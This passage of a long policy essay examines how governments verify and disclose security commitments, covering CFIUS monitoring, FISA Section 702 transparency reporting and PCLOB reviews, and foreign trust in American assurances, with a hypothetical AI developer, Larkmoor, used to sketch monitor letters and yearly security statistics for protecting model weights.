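| Who broke an agreement | Usually a short description without a name | The company's name, if the FCC takes public action |

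In 2007, China Telecom's American subsidiary made five promises to the US government as a condition of its licences. The FCC revoked those licences in 2021, partly because it found that the company had broken two of the promises. Because the agreement was public, anyone could compare the finding with what the company had promised. But compliance reports usually stay private even when the agreement is public, so outsiders may not hear about a breach for years.

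### The latest CFIUS figures

At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, down from 242 a year earlier. Its agencies made 40 site visits, about half the 79 they had made in 2024, as Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes. If the agencies spread their visits evenly, the average wait between visits would be:

2024: 242 / 79 ≈ 3.1 years

2025: 234 / 40 ≈ 5.9 years

They probably visit the riskiest companies more often and rely on reports and monitors for the rest. Gaps in government funding also paused the deadlines on CFIUS's active cases for more than 120 days in total, which may explain some of the fall. But an inspection every six years would be almost useless at an AI lab without someone on site.

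The 2025 report discloses no fines, although Pillsbury cautions that there may have been some. Inspectors found breaches on a number of visits, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. A&O Shearman also quotes a White House policy of February 2025 that favours "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" over perpetual obligations. That approach could work for replacing Larkmoor's cooling connection, but the company will have to guard its weights for as long as anyone might want to steal them.

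The CFIUS website describes nine enforcement actions since 2018 that led to fines, some without naming the company. One company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, leaving the post of security director vacant. Another paid $990,000 because it had twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website, so customers may not have known who owned it. CFIUS can also send a letter recording a violation without imposing a fine. It sent one to a company that failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property, which is close to what happened at Larkmoor.

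Even the totals are hard to check. The website lists four actions from 2024, while the National Law Review reports five penalties that year. One of the four actions involved several parties, which might explain the difference.

### T-Mobile's $60 million penalty

T-Mobile, which is majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed an agreement with CFIUS in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile did not take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also found that the company did not report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's response. CFIUS concluded that these violations harmed national security.

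In August 2024, CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, the largest it had ever imposed. Naming the company broke with past practice, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). CFIUS says it may disclose more when a company has already made its security agreement public, as T-Mobile had. A lab that kept its agreement secret might therefore avoid being named if it broke the terms.

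According to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), T-Mobile said that technical problems during the merger had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the problem "in a timely manner". T-Mobile and CFIUS disagree about the reporting, unless "timely" covers only some of the incidents. CFIUS didn't publish the dates of the reports, the number of records or the nature of the harm, so outsiders can't resolve this.

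The public could verify that the government had punished T-Mobile and roughly why, which is more than CFIUS usually discloses. But the news came three years after the violations ended, too late to help a customer choosing a phone company in 2021. The fine also equaled only about seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue. For many companies, publicity may be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

### TikTok's monitored American operation

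ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok, bought a similar app called Musical.ly in 2017. In 2019 CFIUS flagged the purchase as a security risk, according to Malwarebytes' *TikTok narrowly avoids a US ban* (2026). Years of negotiation followed, and by August 2022 ByteDance had offered a long draft agreement under which a separate American subsidiary with government-approved directors would control Americans' data. The American software company Oracle would store the data and inspect the app's source code, and other outside firms would monitor and audit the arrangement. Officials could shut the app down if ByteDance broke certain terms.

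The government decided that the draft security agreement wasn't enough, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The public could read the draft only because TikTok filed it in court when it challenged the law. Officials told the judges that the app had about two billion lines of source code, and that Oracle expected to need three years to review them. They doubted that any monitor could reliably catch misconduct in a system that large and changeable. The government also filed secret evidence, but an appeals court and then the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone.

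Gordon (2026) points out in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the outcome was oddly similar to the rejected plan. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over protecting American users' data. According to Sherman (2026), ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture and Oracle became one of its three managing investors. Oracle also stores the data and helps review the source code as the venture's "Trusted Security Partner", according to an announcement on the website of Silver Lake, another investor. Publishing a serious fault could therefore hurt the value of Oracle's investment and the reputation of its cloud service.

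Officials have treated the change of ownership as sufficient for government use. In July the Justice Department cleared federal employees to use TikTok (Miller, 2026, *Trump Cabinet joins TikTok after DOJ clears platform for federal use*). The White House then ended its ban on TikTok on government devices (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*). Outsiders can check much of the ownership, but not whether Oracle's code review works. No report by an independent monitor of the venture appears to be public, and ByteDance has disclosed few details of the arrangement, according to a Reuters story relayed by Net Influencer.

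Congress has also struggled to get answers in public. TikTok agreed to send its security chief to a public roundtable in September and then withdrew, according to the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026). The company is now due to appear on 15 December, according to a Russian news report, Kommersant's *The Information* (2026). The public can currently read more of the agreement the government rejected than of the one it accepted.

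### Who chooses and pays the monitor

Under a typical CFIUS agreement, the company proposes and pays a monitor, the government approves the choice, and the monitor reports to the government. A 2018 law requires CFIUS to ensure that the monitor owes the company no fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the company's interests first. CFIUS also writes terms into agreements to prevent conflicts of interest or have them disclosed. But as long as the company does the hiring, no law can remove the incentive for a monitor who wants another contract to be lenient.

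The best evidence on outside monitors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Normally, each factory hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in the ordinary system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories in that group then polluted less.

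The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It is also easier to repeat a smoke measurement than to reconstruct who had access to a server months ago. Still, the result is a strong reason not to let a lab choose its own monitor. British officials took a middle course with Huawei. The government paid the outside auditor, but Huawei could object to the choice.

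Doing without outside monitors is probably worse than using them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American security regimes, describes cases in which officials relied on companies to assess themselves. The health department later audited a sample of organisations and found that many lacked basic protections for patients' records. The Pentagon's auditors found in 2019 that contractors had not consistently applied required controls, and the Pentagon now requires many of them to undergo outside assessments.

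### RAND's models for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues sketch three ways to enforce security standards on AI developers, plus a fourth option of voluntary cooperation.

| Model | Who would check the lab | What the public could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A law binding all high-risk developers | Government inspectors and break-in testers | Yearly totals without names, and the names of some labs that fail to comply |
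| Authorisation for federal use | An accredited firm that the developer chooses | Which labs hold an authorisation, if officials publish a list |
| An industry consortium | An outside auditor | Each certified model's status in a public registry |

According to the study, the law would provide the most security and burden companies the most. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued, and a regulator could halt the training of a model. The law would also apply to labs that don't want to be tested. But the proposed yearly report would omit labs' names, so readers would learn a name only when a lab was already in trouble. With so few frontier developers, the report would have the same weakness as an anonymous advisory.

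Authorisation for federal use would build on FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal agencies, and officials could start it without a new law. It would have three tiers, matched to RAND's security levels. The lowest would cover SL1 to SL3, so a customer who saw only that Larkmoor held a "low" authorisation couldn't tell whether it could stop industrial spies or only amateurs. The highest would require the equivalent of SL5, which RAND judged unachievable in 2024. If that is still true, officials would have to keep every lab out of top-secret work or certify one that had not met the standard. An authorisation might last two years, with scans and further audits in between. The developer would choose its assessor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, although here the assessor would risk losing its accreditation.

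A consortium would draw on the labs' own expertise, and of the three models it most clearly promises public information, through its registry. However, the labs would help write the standards they had to meet, and any lab could decline to join. In the industry-run schemes that RAND studied, enforcement still depended on government-authorised powers. A consortium would have to rely mainly on reputation to enforce its standards, and its members might be reluctant to expel a rival for a fault they shared.

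Governments could combine the best parts of these models by legally requiring every frontier developer to undergo assessment, as in the first model, and publishing each lab's result in a registry like the consortium's. The registry would need to show the security level, the date and any open exceptions, because readers couldn't learn these from the word "certified" alone.

### Federally funded research centres as assessors

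An assessor could be a federally funded research and development centre rather than a commercial firm. These centres are independently run organisations that work mainly for government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes using them for the classified model tests under Executive Order 14409, and its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The proposal does not cover the protection of model weights.

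According to the proposal, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The research centres would act as third-party assessors, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The centres don't depend on developers' money, because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, which should limit the extra cost and delay.

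Most of this reasoning would carry over to weight security. A centre with cleared staff could read the intelligence about Larkmoor's cooling contractor, which an ordinary auditor couldn't. But the public needs the centre to be independent of the government as well as the lab. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to embarrass the Pentagon, which may be one of Larkmoor's customers. If an agency keeps the final decision, it could also soften or withhold the centre's findings, unless the centre has its own right to publish a conclusion.

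### A yearly letter about Larkmoor

Suppose Larkmoor signs a security agreement as a condition of its federal contracts, since CFIUS could bind the company only if a foreign investor bought into it. The agency picks the monitor, and Larkmoor pays a fixed fee into an account that the agency controls. The monitor serves one three-year term and can't work for Larkmoor for two years afterwards. It sends its full report to the agency and to Larkmoor's independent directors on the same day. A research centre repeats a random sample of the monitor's checks.

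The agreement's text is public except for technical details, and it requires the monitor to publish a letter every January. The first might read:

> We checked whether Larkmoor kept its security agreement with the government between 1 January and 31 December 2027. The agency chose us and set our fee, which Larkmoor paid. We have no other business with either. The agreement contains 14 duties. Larkmoor kept 11 and broke two, and we could not check one. It replaced its cooling contractor's remote connection on 9 April, nine days late. From 3 June to 22 July it had no approved security officer and gave six employees access to model weights without the required approval. We found no sign that any of them copied the weights. We could not confirm that Larkmoor keeps complete access records, because two days in June are missing. We made 12 visits, four without notice. Larkmoor refused us entry once,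 for three hours. We did not try to break in, and keeping the agreement does not prove that a thief would fail. The agency removed technical details from this letter but did not change our findings.

The missing records are the most worrying item because they date from the month when Larkmoor was granting access improperly and had no security officer most of the time. A score of 11 out of 14 would not have shown this. The letter can mention the cooling connection because Larkmoor has replaced it.

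A customer could compare each finding with the public agreement, as anyone could with China Telecom's broken promises. She could also ask Larkmoor why it took seven weeks to fill the post. If the company told her it had "fully complied with its government security agreement", she would know the claim was false.

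## Continuing disclosure and outside review: surveillance after Snowden

The monitor would write to the public about Larkmoor every January. American intelligence agencies have published yearly figures about their own surveillance since 2014, and they started because of a leak. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long.

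The NSA ran that programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Snowden also exposed collection under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies inevitably collect Americans' messages with those foreigners too, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court of federal judges, approves the rules for a year at a time.

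### Statistics, court opinions and number bands

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 made many of the yearly statistics compulsory. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) has the latest figures.

| Section 702 figure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Americans' names, numbers and addresses that the FBI searched for | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
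| The same for the CIA, the NSA and the counterterrorism centre | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The number of targets has risen well above the 129,080 reported in HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, which is apparently the figure for 2017. ODNI describes the FBI's increase in 2025 as slight, although it is 34%. Someone defending the FBI could point out that its figure has fallen by 87% since 2023. Because the numbers are public, readers can judge these changes for themselves.

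ODNI also explains the counting rules, without which the figures would be hard to use. The FBI counts each search term once, however often agents use it. But if it runs 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, it counts all 50. A single event can also change a total. The NSA revealed 24,487 Americans' identities to other agencies on request in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, and ODNI attributes the rise to one report about foreign hackers.

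Under the 2015 law, officials must also review the surveillance court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as they can. A 2024 law gave them 180 days for the review. In 2025, ODNI released the court's March opinion on Section 702 after 178 days and a February opinion rejecting a plan for drug cases after 180.

Companies that receive secret orders may publish only rough counts. The 2015 law lets them report twice a year in bands of 1,000 or 500 for separate kinds of order, or in bands of 250 for the total. They can instead report the total once a year in bands of 100. The lowest band always starts at zero, so in bands of 500 a company that received no orders looks the same as one that received 499. A rise from 490 to 510 would put the company in the next band and could look like a sharp increase. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in a federal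 appeals court in 2023.

The bands stop a foreign spy from learning that a small email provider has never received an order and is therefore safe to use, but they also keep its customers from learning much.

### The 2014 report on telephone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a five-member agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. According to freegovinfo.info, thirteen senators asked it for an unclassified report on the surveillance that Snowden had exposed. In January 2014, the Board published a 238-page report on the collection of phone records. The Board's chairman presented the findings to a House committee in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014).

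The Board's members had high-level clearances and a legal right to see the executive branch's records, including secret ones. They received classified briefings from the agencies and visited the NSA. They also held public meetings with critics, former officials and technology companies.

The government had listed 54 terrorism cases in which its surveillance helped, and said the phone records contributed to 12 of them. The Board read the classified material on those cases and asked what the records added to information the FBI already had or could have obtained by ordinary means. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation. In one case the programme arguably identified an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have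 found him anyway.

Three of the five members concluded that the government should end the programme, which they said "lacks a viable legal foundation" (quoted by the digital rights group EFF, 2014). The other two dissented, arguing that the courts should decide whether the programme was legal. They also thought that judging it by the number of plots foiled undervalued it, since the records could quickly show that a foreign plot had no American accomplices. The Board printed both dissents in full.

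Intelligence officials reviewed the text for secrets before publication, but they had no say over the Board's conclusions. The Board said the review had not changed its analysis or recommendations. Larkmoor's contract has a similar arrangement.

The Board had already briefed President Obama when he tightened the rules for searching the records, a few days before its report came out. Congress ended bulk collection in the 2015 Act, a month after a federal appeals court held it illegal. The Board's finding was not the only cause of these changes, but it had removed the best argument for keeping the programme, which was that it saved lives.

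Outsiders later got a partial check on the Board's work. In 2020 another appeals court read the classified record in the taxi driver's case. It held that the phone programme had broken the law, and that the record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the investigation. The Board reported the same year that the narrower programme that had replaced bulk collection had cost about $100 million and given the FBI unique information twice. The NSA had already shut it down.

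### Three reports on Section 702

PCLOB has reviewed Section 702 three times.

| Report | Who stood behind it | Main conclusion | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2014 | All five members | The core of the programme is lawful and valuable | Two members wanted a court to approve searches for Americans |
| September 2023 | Three of five members | The programme is valuable but threatens privacy, and a court should approve such searches | Two members preferred reforms within the FBI |
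| April 2026 | Staff, with one member left | The programme is valuable, and recent reforms seem to be working | None recorded |

Between the first two reports, requiring court approval of searches for Americans went from a minority view on the Board to a majority one. By then the Board had learned of many improper FBI searches, but it also had five different members, so it's hard to tell whether the evidence or the appointments mattered more. The dissents at least show readers what the members disagreed about. In 2023 they all agreed that the government should keep the programme, but they differed over how useful the searches for Americans were and who should approve them.

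PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) has no dissent because the Board lacked a quorum to vote on it. On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the removed members sued, and in May a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold. The Board still had one member when the report came out. Its staff could publish only because in October 2024 the Board had adopted a policy for working without a quorum, and in December it had approved the project.

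The staff's work has value. They sent Congress a classified version with much more detail, and in the public one they warned that some FBI agents might be avoiding useful searches out of "audit fatigue" or fear for their careers. But they could offer little more than the government's own account of how it used one disputed power. In 2024 Congress had widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance, which Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, called "dizzying" in testimony. The staff wrote that the government had reported using the new power narrowly. In 2023 a sceptical majority might have pressed for more, or two members might have published their doubts.

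### Violations that the statistics missed

Released court opinions have revealed far more misconduct than ODNI's yearly figures have. A 2011 opinion that officials published after Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. In May 2023 officials released another, which described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had looked up people arrested at protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. ODNI's reports gave totals for the FBI's searches, which don't show how many were improper.

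The FBI first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, then removed duplicates and revised the total to just under three million. ODNI published both numbers, as an agency should when it changes its counting method.

A later and more serious gap involved an FBI tool that let agents filter messages they had already retrieved. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, agents could use a drop-down menu to focus on particular people. The FBI did not count this as a search, as the public learned from the opinion released in September 2025. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, argues that the published totals were therefore incomplete. Nobody has published how many uses went uncounted. Some of the reported fall in FBI searches could be due to agents using the filter instead.

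PCLOB's staff reported that 98.5% of the FBI's searches between April and November 2024 followed the rules, which is reassuring, but only about the searches that auditors could see.

### What happened to public trust

In July 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data. By January 2014, after Obama's speech announcing reforms, only 40% did. Half of those polled had heard nothing about his proposals, and most of the rest thought they would make little difference to privacy.

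Public opinion then shifted for reasons other than the transparency reports. In 2013, 47% of Americans told Pew that counterterrorism policy had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% said it had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 28% said it had gone too far and 56% said it had not gone far enough.

The longest comparison comes from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which asked about reading foreigners' emails without a warrant. Americans favoured this by 47% to 30% in 2011 but opposed it by 46% to 27% in 2021, after ODNI had published statistics for seven years. The polls measured approval rather than trust, and someone can believe every published statistic and still dislike the programme. But they give no sign that the statistics increased support.

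Academic studies are not much more encouraging. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that fewer people read Wikipedia's articles on terrorism-related subjects after June 2013, and that readership was still declining in the summer of 2014. Other changes in the news could explain part of this. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen et al., 2013) reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had small and sometimes negative effects on trust. The negative effects may occur because people learn things about a government that they don't like.

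Nobody seems to have separated the effect of disclosure on trust from the effect of changes in the law. Before-and-after polls can't separate them because the 2015 Act ended bulk collection and expanded reporting at the same time. The timing of the decline in FBI searches is a little more useful. Searches fell from nearly three million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, after the FBI had changed its own systems and before Congress acted. They then fell to 5,518 once the 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each one. Filtering aside, Americans had a better reason to trust the FBI in 2024 because agents were doing less of what people objected to, and the statistics let Americans see that.

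Disclosure probably had more effect through legislators than through the public. After the 2023 revelations, a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Legislators also care who runs the programme, so their support can fall in ways that no yearly table could prevent. Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed for a time when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead ODNI briefly in 2026, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

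### The opinion that nobody released

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it to 30 April, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* noted, and then to 12 June, when it let the law lapse. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved another year of it on 17 March and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Supporters want to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill, but whether the bill would include it was still undecided in mid-November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

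The March opinion is still secret. Wyden (2026), a senator who has long criticised the programme, told colleagues that the opinion describes serious abuses. The court objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io article that relays WIRED's reporting. The Intelligence Committee's leaders from both parties had asked for the opinion to be released by 15 May, before the Senate debated renewal.

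The 180-day limit expired on 13 September. ODNI describes it as a deadline for the review, but *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that officials are breaking the law by withholding the text. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the text on 24 November. By then the administration had missed the deadline for this reportedly unfavorable opinion, although it had met the deadline for opinions that mostly approved of its conduct.

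Before an early vote on renewal, the government sent members of Congress unclassified talking points about the ruling, according to The American Prospect. PCLOB's favourable staff report came out 16 days after the court ruled. People following the debate could read the government's summary of its problems and a mostly positive review, but not the court's opinion itself.

A deadline works better if missing it has a consequence. A court may eventually order the release, but the vote on the defence bill could come first. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, faced a similar delay in the spring when it sued for records of FBI violations. The FBI finished reviewing some pages on 23 March and then held them for more than two weeks while Congress debated renewal.

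### Yearly figures for Larkmoor

Larkmoor's agency should publish a few exact numbers every 31 January. Ranges would be useless, because "0–99 serious findings" would cover any lab in any year. The table for 2026 might look like this.

| Figure | Larkmoor in 2026 | How someone could game it | What to print beside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercises run | 1, plus a retest | Run several short, easy ones | 39 days of testing; 4 of 10 objectives reached |
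| Serious findings | 4 | Call some of them moderate, or test less | The definition, and who applied it |
| Median repair time | 21.5 days | Leave out unfinished repairs, or split up quick ones | Number still open (1) and the age of the oldest (76 days) |
| Copies of the weights outside the main store | 1 | Search fewer servers | Share of servers searched |

The median repair time needs the most care. Suppose that Larkmoor made its three finished repairs 6, 15 and 28 days after testing ended on 16 October. If it reported only those, the median would be 15 days. The cooling contractor's connection, still open after 76 days at the end of the year, belongs in the list too:

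6, 15, 28, 76 or more: median = (15 + 28) / 2 = 21.5 days

But the median would be the same if Larkmoor left the connection open for ten years, so readers also need the age of the oldest open weakness. The company could also lower the median without fixing anything faster, by splitting findings. If it persuaded the agency to record the weakness it fixed in six days as five separate ones, five of the eight entries on the list would be 6 days, and the median would drop to 6 days.

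Serious findings can fall because nobody looked. If the team found one in 10 days of testing in 2027, Larkmoor could boast of a 75% improvement. The rate would have barely changed:

2026: 4 / 39 ≈ 0.10 findings per day

2027: 1 / 10 = 0.10 findings per day

Even this rate is crude, since testers find the easiest weaknesses first and a different team may do better or worse. The rate would still stop most people from repeating the boast.

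The FBI's filter suggests another way to distort the count. If the agency counted only weaknesses that its own team found, Larkmoor could search its systems the week before an exercise and keep the results out of the count. The search would be very good for security, but it would make the statistics misleading. The agency should define a serious finding by what an intruder could do with it, such as reading the weights or taking over equipment that protects them, and count it no matter who found it. It should list Larkmoor's own discoveries separately, so that the company doesn't look worse for searching hard. If the definition changes, the agency should recalculate the earlier years and publish both versions.

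Officials should clear these definitions for release once, before the first exercise. The numbers would then need only a quick check each January for anything that could lead a thief to an open weakness. The agency should send them to the outside reader and to GAO on the day it finishes counting. If the agency hasn't published the table by 31 January, the outside reader should have the right to publish it the next morning. PCLOB's staff could still publish in 2026 because the Board, while it still had a quorum, had made a rule for working without one. Larkmoor's contract should likewise name a second person who can publish the table if the reader's post is empty.

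## Getting the assurance accepted abroad

Staff at a hospital in Zurich or a ministry in Delhi could read the January figures for Larkmoor, the invented developer, as easily as an American could. But they would have to decide whether to believe the US government's statement about one of its own companies without being able to vote out the officials who published it or ask a member of Congress to investigate.

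Foreign readers have reasons to doubt an American assurance. The US government wants foreigners to buy American AI. Even in a statement about encryption on 5 December 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation with AI companies essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The officials who write the assurance work for a president who can dismiss them. Foreign readers may also suspect that the government can break into the products it vouches for.

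### Crypto AG and Dual_EC

For decades governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the firm and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages. More than 120 countries became customers, but not the Soviet Union or China, which suspected the firm had Western links. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters published the full story in February 2020.

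Switzerland's reputation helped to sell the machines. Swiss police investigated the company in the 1990s, after Iran had jailed one of its salesmen, but did not confirm that the machines were rigged. In 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind the company. One government office can therefore mislead customers in good faith about something that another office knows.

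Dual_EC was an official American standard. Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC, a generator that the NSA had promoted. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator held a secret number *s*, released most of one coordinate of *sQ*, and took a coordinate of *sP* as its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. Then:

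*sP* = *s*(*eQ*) = *e*(*sQ*)

She could reconstruct *sQ* from the output, multiply it by *e*, and get the next secret and every number after it. The generator held back 16 bits of each output, so she would have to try about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. Nobody else had a practical way to find *e*.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007, though they couldn't tell whether anyone had the number. NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST then advised people to stop using the generator. Until then, buyers who trusted the American standard were worse off than those who trusted the two researchers.

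Foreign readers also can't just assume the opposite of what an intelligence agency says, because suspicion can be wrong. In the 1970s critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the internal tables of DES, an earlier encryption standard. Around 1990 academics published a powerful new kind of attack, and it emerged that the designers at IBM, who had consulted the NSA, had already known about it and chosen tables that resisted it. The critics were right, though, that the keys were too short.

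### What a government loses by endorsing a bad product

If American agencies run their own work on Larkmoor's models, a theft would hurt them too, so they have a reason to be honest with themselves about Larkmoor's security. But a government's own use of a product is reassuring only about weaknesses that anyone could exploit. The weakness in Dual_EC was useful only to someone who held *e*, so an agency holding it might have thought its own side was safe. An attack on Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, showed that this assumption was risky. Juniper used Dual_EC with its own choice of *Q*. In 2012 an intruder secretly replaced *Q*, which would have let the intruder read some customers' traffic, and Juniper didn't announce the change until December 2015.

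American and foreign interests mostly coincide on preventing the theft of weights, since neither side wants criminals or a hostile state to have a copy. They may conflict over whether American officials can get a foreign customer's data from Larkmoor. The agency's statement is therefore more credible on theft than it would be on access to data, which it doesn't cover.

A false statement would also be costly if someone exposed it. However, exposure took seven years for Dual_EC and 50 for Crypto AG. Suppose that a lie has a 2% chance of coming out in any year. An official who expects to stay in her job for four years faces this chance of still being there when it does:

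1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

Her successors would probably bear the consequences. The agency can make its word more credible abroad by ensuring that any false assurance would be exposed sooner. Its commitment to release the classified paragraph about Larkmoor's unresolved weakness, due out on 30 September 2027, would do this.

### Secret evidence and joint teams

An American agency can show an allied government the classified report. Shared evidence helped persuade NATO that Russia had broken the INF Treaty. But a government that receives a report doesn't always get access to the source behind it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, German intelligence passed on claims about mobile germ-weapon factories from a defector codenamed Curveball. American agencies had almost no direct access to him, but American officials made his claims central to their public case for war. He later admitted that he had lied.

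The memory of Iraq has sometimes led allies to doubt intelligence that was correct. In early 2022, several European governments doubted American and British warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, despite extensive briefings. An ally that does accept secret evidence must usually promise not to repeat it, so it can tell its own public only that it agrees.

A joint team lets the ally report its own findings. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. They developed a measuring device that hid the sensitive readings and showed only a red or green light. Both sides had to trust the device, so both needed to help design and inspect it. Similarly, an ally would learn more from a test of Larkmoor if its own staff chose some of the attacks than if they watched an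 American demonstration.

However, joint work requires the partners to agree on a text, and they may agree only on something general. In June 2026, allied bodies warned about AI-powered cyberattacks without mentioning any AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

### Where mutual recognition stops

About 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria agreement, which covers products such as firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national body certifies the result, and the other members accept it without repeating the work. Members also review one another's certification bodies. The Common Criteria's seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

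| Level | What the laboratory examines | Attacker it assumes | Recognition under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAL1–2 | Behaviour, documents and basic design | Basic skill and resources | Yes |
| EAL3 | The developer's working practices in more detail | Basic | Only through a shared product profile |
| EAL4 | Some of the source code as well | Slightly more capable | Only through a shared product profile |
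| EAL5–7 | Increasingly rigorous design evidence, up to formal proofs | Moderate to high | No |

Until 2014 the agreement covered everything up to EAL4. Members then lowered the general limit to EAL2, but kept recognizing some more demanding checks for products whose requirements they had written together. They wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost. At higher levels, results depend more on the testers' skill and judgment, and good testing may use attack methods that a country won't share. Members may also refuse a certificate for a system that will hold classified information. Some European countries recognize higher levels among themselves, mainly for smart cards and similar hardware.

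A treaty like this for AI labs would probably cover only attackers too weak to make it useful, because the attackers who matter most are well above "basic". Common Criteria certificates also cover a particular version of a product, whereas Larkmoor's defences change every day. Governments could still borrow the idea of shared profiles. They could agree on what counts as a copy of the weights, or which objectives every break-in team must attempt, and let each country decide how far to trust the result.

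Companies have also invited foreign officials to inspect their code. Microsoft began offering governments access to Windows source code in 2003, and Russia and China both signed up. They have since pushed their agencies towards domestic software, partly for industrial reasons, so inspection evidently didn't fully reassure them. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where outsiders could review its code. The United States still banned sales of its software in 2024, arguing that Russia could compel the company to misuse its access to customers' computers. As Britain found with Huawei, examiners also need to know that the code they read is the code that runs. Inspection poses a further risk for Larkmoor, because every foreign official who inspects its defences learns something about how to get past them.

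### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

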